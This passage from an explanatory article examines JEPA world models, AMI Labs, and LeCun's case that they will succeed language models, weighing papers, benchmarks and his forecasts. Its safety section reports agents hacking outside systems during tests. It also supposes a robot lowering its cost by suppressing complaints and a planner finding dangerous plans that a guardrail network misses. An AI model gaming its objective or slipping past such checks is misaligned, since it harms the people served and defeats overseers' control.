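The best-known results for this approach come from Meta and universities, not AMI. Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, while LeCun still worked there. Researchers there first trained the model, without action data, on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the representation of what was missing. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on video of robot arms to learn how an arm's movements change the scene.

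The second stage needed less than 62 hours of robot video, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The model then controlled arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, and it could pick up objects and put them down when given pictures of the goal. Meta reported that it did this successfully 65% to 80% of the time with unfamiliar objects. These results are good evidence that watching video can replace a lot of practice with robots. But the tasks were short, and for picking and placing, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, which removed much of the planning.

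LeWorldModel, from March 2026, is far smaller, with 15 million parameters, about 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor. It trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, and it learns directly from recorded frames and actions, without rewards or a ready-made encoder. The paper lists five authors, including LeCun, with affiliations at New York University, Mila in Montreal, Samsung and Brown University, but not AMI.

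Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into a target position, LeWorldModel had an 18% higher success rate than the earlier model with the seven-term loss. It also beat DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder trained on about 124 million images. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions with a robot arm. LeWorldModel did worst, relative to its rivals, on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that such a simple world has too few variables to fill the many-dimensional bell curve that the regulariser requires.

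LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, because it represents each frame with about 1/200 as many tokens. The team also tested whether the model could detect impossible events, a test an infant could pass. Its prediction error jumped when an object teleported but rose much less, and not significantly, when an object changed colour. The model had therefore learned that objects don't vanish and reappear elsewhere.

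*RoboJEPA* (October 2026) presents a much larger model, a predictor with 8 billion parameters trained on data from several kinds of real robot. It also gives rules for dividing computing power between model size and data, which correctly forecast the results of larger training runs. LLM developers used similar rules to justify ever bigger models, so this removes one reason to doubt that JEPA can be scaled up.

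### When the representation matches the world

A model can plan well in a few simulations without describing the world correctly. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves under what conditions LeJEPA, a simplified relative of LeWorldModel, is guaranteed to recover the true variables behind its images. LeJEPA uses the same bell-curve regulariser as LeWorldModel but has no actions and no predictor. It pulls the representations of neighbouring frames together while keeping the whole set spread out.

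The theorem assumes that the true variables, such as an object's position and the brightness of the light, are independent of one another, that each follows a Gaussian distribution, and that each changes from frame to frame as

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the old value survives. An unknown process then turns the variables into pictures. Under these conditions, the best possible LeJEPA representation equals the true variables up to a rotation or reflection.

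The proof relies on distortion making a variable less predictable. Suppose ρ is 0.9. If the representation encodes the cup's position faithfully, its values in neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9. For a quadratic distortion of the position, the correlation falls to 0.9², or 0.81, and for a cubic one to about 0.73. LeJEPA's loss for each variable is twice the gap between the correlation and 1, so it is 0.20 for the faithful version and 0.38 for the quadratic one. Training therefore favours the undistorted variables. The remaining rotation is harmless when the planner measures distances, because rotation doesn't change them.

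Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. Among worlds whose variables are independent, keep the same overall distribution over time, and change by added noise, the guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian. Many everyday quantities aren't Gaussian. A cup's height, for example, clusters around two values, the table and the floor. Some quantities aren't independent either, such as the cup's height and speed during a fall. Another of their theorems shows that small training errors do only limited damage, but it also assumes a Gaussian world. LeJEPA may still work well in other worlds, as its results on ordinary photographs suggest, but without these guarantees.

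### Blind to speed

The theorem also requires the picture to contain the variable. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) points out that a single sharp frame doesn't show speed. A photograph of a cup in mid-air looks the same whether the cup is falling or rising. LeWorldModel's predictor can use three past frames, but its training target is always the representation of one frame, which can't include information missing from that frame, however large the encoder is.

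Zhang and colleagues checked this on the published versions of LeWorldModel. They trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to read physical quantities from the representations. The probes recovered position almost perfectly but did no better than chance on velocity, even with three frames. In another test, they gave the model two Push-T scenes that looked identical but had blocks moving in opposite directions. The two scenes ended up more than 230 pixels apart in the simulator, but the model's predictions for them barely differed, and it got the direction right 47.5% of the time.

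The flaw also affects planning. In the toy example, a cup at rest at 3 and a cup sliding through 3 at full speed both score 0, so stopping the cup there doesn't improve the planner's score. The standard version of Push-T hides this because its heavy damping stops objects almost immediately.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a fix, which is to split the representation into one code for position and another for motion and train the model to predict both. The network computes the motion code from the differences between recent frames. On tasks that required stopping at a goal, this cut the final distance from the goal by 55% for a pendulum and 64% for a pole balanced on a cart. The blindness therefore comes from the choice of prediction target, which developers can change without going back to predicting pixels.

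Velocity explains only part of the problem. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested LeWorldModel and two other models on three simple simulated machines. They ran each model forward and compared its predicted representations with the representations of what actually happened. None of the three modelled the machines faithfully. The two other models, one of them a predecessor of Dreamer 4, often earned high rewards anyway, apparently because their controllers had learned to work around bad predictions. LeWorldModel has no separate controller to do this, so it failed.

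LeWorldModel earned a reward of 757 on the cart-and-pole task when it received the exact physical state, but only 151 from pictures. Adding the true velocities to the pictures raised that to 178. The model could predict ten steps ahead quite accurately, but swinging the pole upright takes longer than that. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then scrambled the exact state with a reversible formula, which loses no information. The model still worked with one layer of scrambling but failed with two, so it struggles to untangle its input even when the input contains everything it needs.

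Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, unlike Zhang and colleagues, recovered much of the velocity from three frames with non-linear probes, perhaps because the two groups used different probes and tasks. They present their results as counterexamples, not as proof that every latent world model fails, and neither group tested V-JEPA 2 or RoboJEPA. Larger models may be better at separating the information in images, but size alone won't help a model whose target leaves out speed.

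### Would such a system be safe?

AMI says its systems will be "controllable and safe" because they will plan "subject to safety guardrails". The toy planner shows how this could work. Suppose the cup must never stop at position 2, where there is a hot plate, and the robot can now push it two units at once. An engineer adds 100 to the score of any plan that includes a stop at 2. The previous best plan, +1, +1, +1, now scores 100. The plan +1, +2, 0 moves the cup from 1 straight to 3 and scores 0, so the planner chooses it. The engineer has changed the robot's behaviour without retraining anything and can check which plans the rule excludes.

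LeCun's 2022 design includes a fixed module, the intrinsic cost, that determines what the agent ultimately tries to achieve or avoid. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that nobody knows how to write one that would keep a highly capable agent on its designers' side. He said LeCun's suggestions, such as a built-in drive for empathy, describe the desired result but not how to program it. For example, if a household robot's cost rises whenever people complain, it could lower that cost by serving them well or by making it hard for them to complain, and a better world model would help it find both solutions.

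LeCun treats safety as ordinary engineering. In an October 2026 interview with Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he said that recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside systems were "totally preventable". He blamed badly designed test environments and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". This is a fair criticism of the test environments, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, who worries about agents that do what they were asked and produce results nobody wanted.

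AMI's case for guardrails is stronger in its first markets. A chemical plant has temperature and pressure limits that engineers can write down, and operators can shut the plant down if the planner fails. Even there, the guardrails depend on the model's representation. The hot plate rule works because 2 always means the same place, but a real latent representation has no such labels. Engineers would need to train another network to recognize danger in it, and a planner that searches through thousands of plans may find a dangerous one that this network passes as safe, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent exploited flaws in its dream environment. A model whose representation leaves out speed also couldn't enforce a rule about setting things down gently.

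### What AMI has disclosed

AMI names industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as its target markets. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that the company is building "generic foundation models" for any situation where an intelligent system has to run something physical. AMI's home page describes the method in a few sentences but names no model, product or test result. On the same page, the company promises open publications and open-source software, and LeCun told WIRED that AI is too powerful for any one private company to control.

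SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that LeCun said AMI would release its first models "quickly". The encyclopedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* describes a research organization that doesn't expect a saleable product for around five years. These could both be true if the first models are for researchers. AMI plans to develop its technology with companies in fields such as manufacturing and biomedicine. However, its first official partner is Nabla, LeBrun's previous company, so the partnership is weak evidence of outside demand.

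## Will world models succeed language models? The arguments and the evidence

AMI Labs has no product to test, and Marble and Atlas don't compete with chatbots, so the idea that world models will succeed LLMs still rests on arguments and laboratory results. It combines three claims, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the others.

- **The plateau claim:** LLMs will soon stop improving. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued something like this since his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.
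- **The physical claim:** models that learn mainly from text can't master the physical world. LeCun and Li both believe this.
- **The replacement claim:** a different kind of system will take over from LLMs. This is LeCun's view. Li is harder to place, because World Labs built Atlas on the same network design that chatbots use.

At a Paris conference in July 2026, LeCun said that LLMs are useful and good with sequences of symbols but will not lead to real intelligence. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* put his remarks under a heading about LLMs hitting a wall, which is a broader claim than he made.

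### A four-year-old's eyes

LeCun's favourite argument compares the text that trains an LLM with what a small child sees. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) gives the arithmetic from a recent interview:

text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Large language models are trained on nearly all the public text on the internet, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. A child's optic nerves have carried the same amount of data by the age of four. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

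The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of information. By this count, a child who stares at a blank ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2.4 billion tokens of text. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second. At that rate, 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes, and LeCun's figure is about 1.6 million times larger. Their estimate is probably too low for this purpose, since it measures what people do with their senses and not everything the brain learns from them. But reasonable measures still differ by a factor of a million, so it means little that two totals both come out near 10¹⁴ bytes.

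LeCun accepts that video is redundant and considers this an advantage. He has a point, because a network can only learn to predict data that contains patterns, and pure noise has none. But V-JEPA 2's training video lasts over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and the model still can't do most of what a four-year-old can. Internet clips are a poor substitute for a child's experience, since the viewer can't touch anything, but the amount of visual data is evidently not the main obstacle. People born blind also reach human-level intelligence without any of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data that LeCun cites.

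The argument is also aimed at models that learn only from text, but the leading models now learn from images too. LeCun replies that cutting images into tokens and mixing them with text misses most of what matters about the physical world. That may be true, but it is a claim about how a network should represent images, and counting bytes doesn't support it.

### One wrong step, and tasks that take 27 hours

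LeCun's other main argument concerns errors. An LLM writes one token at a time and builds on what it has already written. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and one mistake ruins the answer, then

chance that n steps all succeed = (1 − e)ⁿ

In 2023 LeCun argued on a slide that autoregressive language models were doomed, using a formula in which the chance of a correct answer falls with each step. With an error rate of 1% per step, a hundred steps in a row succeed only 37% of the time. This result depends heavily on assuming that errors are independent and that nothing can repair them.

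| Assumption, with an average error rate of 1% | Chance that 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and final | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% |
| The system notices and repairs nine errors in ten | 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% |
| One task in ten is hard, with a 10% error rate, and the rest are error-free | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% |

Programmers routinely work under the second assumption. They run the code, read the error message and try again, and AI agents now do the same.

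The evaluator METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. If each hour counts as one step in LeCun's formula, the failure rate fell from 50% an hour to about 2.5%. The comparison is rough because METR has since moved to harder tasks. Still, even if errors do compound, developers can reduce e.

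Mathematics gives similar evidence. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood since 1946. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, on December 4, with the main result proved in the proof-checking language Lean. IT之家 compares LeCun's view with a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who thinks LLMs lack the creative leaps of human genius and need to build physical intuition in simulated worlds before they derive formulas. The two disproofs make Zahavy's view hard to maintain for mathematics, and the plateau claim was plainly wrong about 2026.

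These results don't test the claim about the physical world. METR's 27-hour figure comes largely from software tasks with checkable answers, and a model can discard a failed proof with almost no consequences, whereas a robot that breaks a cup can't undo the damage. The buildup of errors described by LeCun's formula is therefore a bigger problem for robots than for chatbots, including robots that use world models. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) note in *From Kepler to Newton* that errors build up especially badly in models that predict continuous numbers, because a prediction can drift without limit. Choosing from a fixed list of tokens provides a kind of error correction, since each choice returns the model to a permitted value. JEPA predicts continuous numbers, so it lacks this protection.

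### Taxi routes and orbits

Researchers can also ask whether a network trained to predict sequences learns the structure that produced them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this using the streets of Manhattan, where that structure is the street map. They turned real taxi journeys into lists of compass directions, each beginning with the journey's start and destination, and trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch to predict the next turn. The transformers were trained only on these lists, without a map.

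The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. Vafa and colleagues then tried a stricter test. Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination have the same legal routes ahead of them, however they got there. A network that has learned the map accurately should therefore allow the same continuations for both. The shortest-route network scored only 0.10 out of 1. When the team reconstructed the map implied by another network's routes, it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

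This mattered when the taxi had to leave its route. The team sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The shortest-route network completed 99% of trips without detours, 69% when 1% of turns were replaced, and 8% when 10% were. But a network trained on random wandering still completed 97% of trips when half of its turns were replaced. Both were transformers that learned to predict the next turn. The wandering network was larger and had far more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the routes, but their variety probably helped, since shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that making the network deeper also improved results on this benchmark substantially, while making it wider hardly helped.

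A year later, Vafa's group moved from streets to planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. The group then trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to

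m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the way the orbit network represented positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training it had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. They instead gave a transformer the plain coordinates and added noise during training so that it learned to tolerate its own errors. With a long memory, it fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned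 Newton's forces. This shows that the failure was not inherent in transformers, though the model did not discover physics unaided, since the designers knew which law they wanted and their restriction suits it.

These experiments are good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a correct model of the world. They are weaker evidence about frontier LLMs, which are much larger, were trained on physics textbooks and map directions, and can write a program to simulate an orbit instead of predicting the next position directly. The 2024 study did include some LLMs of its day. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about three people in three seats, but it scored only 0.21 on a version of the same-corner test, in which different clues left the same seating plans possible. That score shouldn't be used to judge current models. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*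 (2025), Vafa asked of AI models only "have they done it so far?" Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a correct world model for JEPA either, since LeWorldModel failed similar tests on simple machines.

### The model 660 times smaller

On October 29, 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero, who both list AMI Labs among their affiliations, published a study that seemed to show a small JEPA beating a giant LLM. In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, Cadot (2026) summarized the study as claiming that a small model given good training data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. Cadot also quoted an influencer who said LeCun had been right.

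The actual comparison was much narrower. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) measured whether text models group captions the way an image model groups the matching pictures. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, they found the ten most similar pictures according to DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and the ten captions most similar to its caption according to a text model. The score is the share of pictures in the first list whose captions appear in the second. It rises if, for example, the captions "a cup on a table" and "a mug on a desk" are close and their photographs are close too.

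The text JEPA, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184, meaning that an average of 1.8 of the ten neighbours matched. Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 LLM with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154, or about 1.5 neighbours. Both scored well above the roughly 0.01 expected from random guessing.

The test doesn't measure whether a model can predict what happens when someone pushes the cup. The theory in the paper also excludes JEPAs that predict the results of actions, which are the kind AMI needs for its world models. The small model got indirect help from images, because a captioning program with access to the pictures wrote two of the three training texts for each one. In a smaller experiment, replacing those captions with paraphrases by a text-only program cut the score from 0.107 to 0.060. A match with DINOv2 also doesn't establish that a model matches the world. The benchmark comes from the hypothesis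 that large networks converge on one shared representation of reality, which Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, calls somewhat controversial.

The study's better evidence comes from a comparison that received less attention. Balestriero and LeCun trained two networks of the same size on the same texts. The network that learned by matching different descriptions of the same picture scored 0.184, and the one that learned by predicting the next token scored 0.111. Next-token prediction is therefore an inefficient way to train for this one purpose.

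### Rooms and robots

Tests of spatial reasoning address the physical claim more directly. *Thinking in Space*, a December 2024 paper whose authors include both Li and AMI's Saining Xie, used more than 5,000 questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects were. People answered about 79% correctly, and the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 45%. Asking the models to reason step by step in words didn't help. Asking Gemini to sketch a map of the room before answering raised its accuracy on comparing distances from 46% to 56%. Gemini 1.5 is long out of date, so the gap is weak evidence about today's models, but the map result supports Li's argument for an explicit record of where things are.

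LeCun prefers to point to what machines still can't do. According to The Next Web, he notes that no car drives itself everywhere in all conditions, no domestic robot exists, and no machine can match a ten-year-old or even a house cat. These are fair objections to the claim that LLMs have nearly solved intelligence. But no JEPA system does these things either, so the examples don't favour either design.

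In November 2026, *LA-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) directly compared controllers on real robots. The researchers built their controller on Meta's V-JEPA 2.1, a model already trained to represent video, and trained the rest from scratch on demonstrations of four robot-arm tasks. The strongest alternative, π0.5, builds on a model trained on language and images and had already been trained on other robot data. Two other controllers build on a video generator. Each controller was tested 20 times on each task.

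| Controller | Built on | Pushing a T-shaped block (of 20) | Setting out dishes (of 20) | All four tasks (of 80) | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| La-JEPA | JEPA video encoder | 15 | 16 | 70 | 25 ms |
| π0.5 | Vision-language model | 11 | 18 | 69 | 72 ms |
| Faster-WAM | Video generator | 13 | 14 | 65 | 51 ms |
| Fast-WAM | Video generator | 14 | 12 | 64 | 88 ms |

La-JEPA and π0.5 effectively tied overall, with a difference of one success in 80. La-JEPA did better at pushing, where contact matters most, and π0.5 did better at the long dish task. La-JEPA achieved this without π0.5's extra robot practice and at about three times the speed. This is a good result for JEPA, though it comes from four tasks on one robot.

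Simulated tests suggest that JEPA's representation is most useful when robot data is scarce, as it usually is. After training on only about 50 demonstrations per task in tidy scenes, La-JEPA succeeded about 34% of the time in scenes with clutter and new textures, while Fast-WAM succeeded 2% of the time. With roughly ten times more data, including cluttered scenes, the largest La-JEPA averaged 93.7% and its best rival, built on an image generator, averaged 93.4%. Some controllers with extra robot training still did better than La-JEPA in the cluttered scenes.

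The representation also mattered more than the prediction. Replacing V-JEPA's representation with one from a video generator lowered performance in cluttered scenes by 28 percentage points, while removing the training task of predicting the future lowered it by about 3. Once the robot is running, La-JEPA goes straight from camera images to actions without predicting the future. Clémente and colleagues have therefore shown that JEPA works well for robot vision, but they didn't test LeCun's larger idea of planning with a world model.

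### Replacement, and LeCun's forecasts

The claim that world models will replace language models has the least evidence, partly because the supposed rivals share so many parts. Atlas accepts text and is a transformer. La-JEPA's controller consists of transformers and processes its instructions with FLAN-T5, a language model from Google. The small text JEPA in the October study is also a transformer. Balestriero and LeCun prove that next-token prediction has the mathematical form of a JEPA, though they consider it a poor one. The main disagreement is about what to train a network to predict. An LLM developer could change the prediction target and keep most of the system, so world models might become part of the successors to today's LLMs instead of replacing them.

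LeCun has put dates on some of his predictions, which makes them easier to judge than most in this debate.

| When and where | Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022, Lex Fridman's podcast | No model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | No date | Wrong |
| March 2023, a conference in New York | In five years, nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive models | March 2028 | Open, but looks wrong |
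| January 2025, Davos | The current kind of LLM would last another three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 | Open |
| October 2025, an MIT symposium | World models would be the dominant design in three to five years | October 2028 to October 2030 | Open |

By March 2023, GPT-4 could explain why an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. LeCun could reply that describing the movement isn't the same as predicting it well enough to catch the object, and that GPT-4 had also learned from images. But he had argued that no text contained this information, and he underestimated how much physics people write down.

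For the 2023 forecast to come true, the leading chatbots and coding agents would have to abandon their basic method within 15 months. World Labs would have to do the same, since Atlas is also autoregressive. LeCun's later forecasts extend to 2030 and are hard to reconcile with his earlier estimate of about a decade.

In the interview that IT之家 reported on November 30, 2026, LeCun repeated his conclusion about text and added that understanding the real world is very hard. He may well be right about text alone, but that claim is safer than his forecasts because it has no deadline and the leading developers already train their models on more than text.
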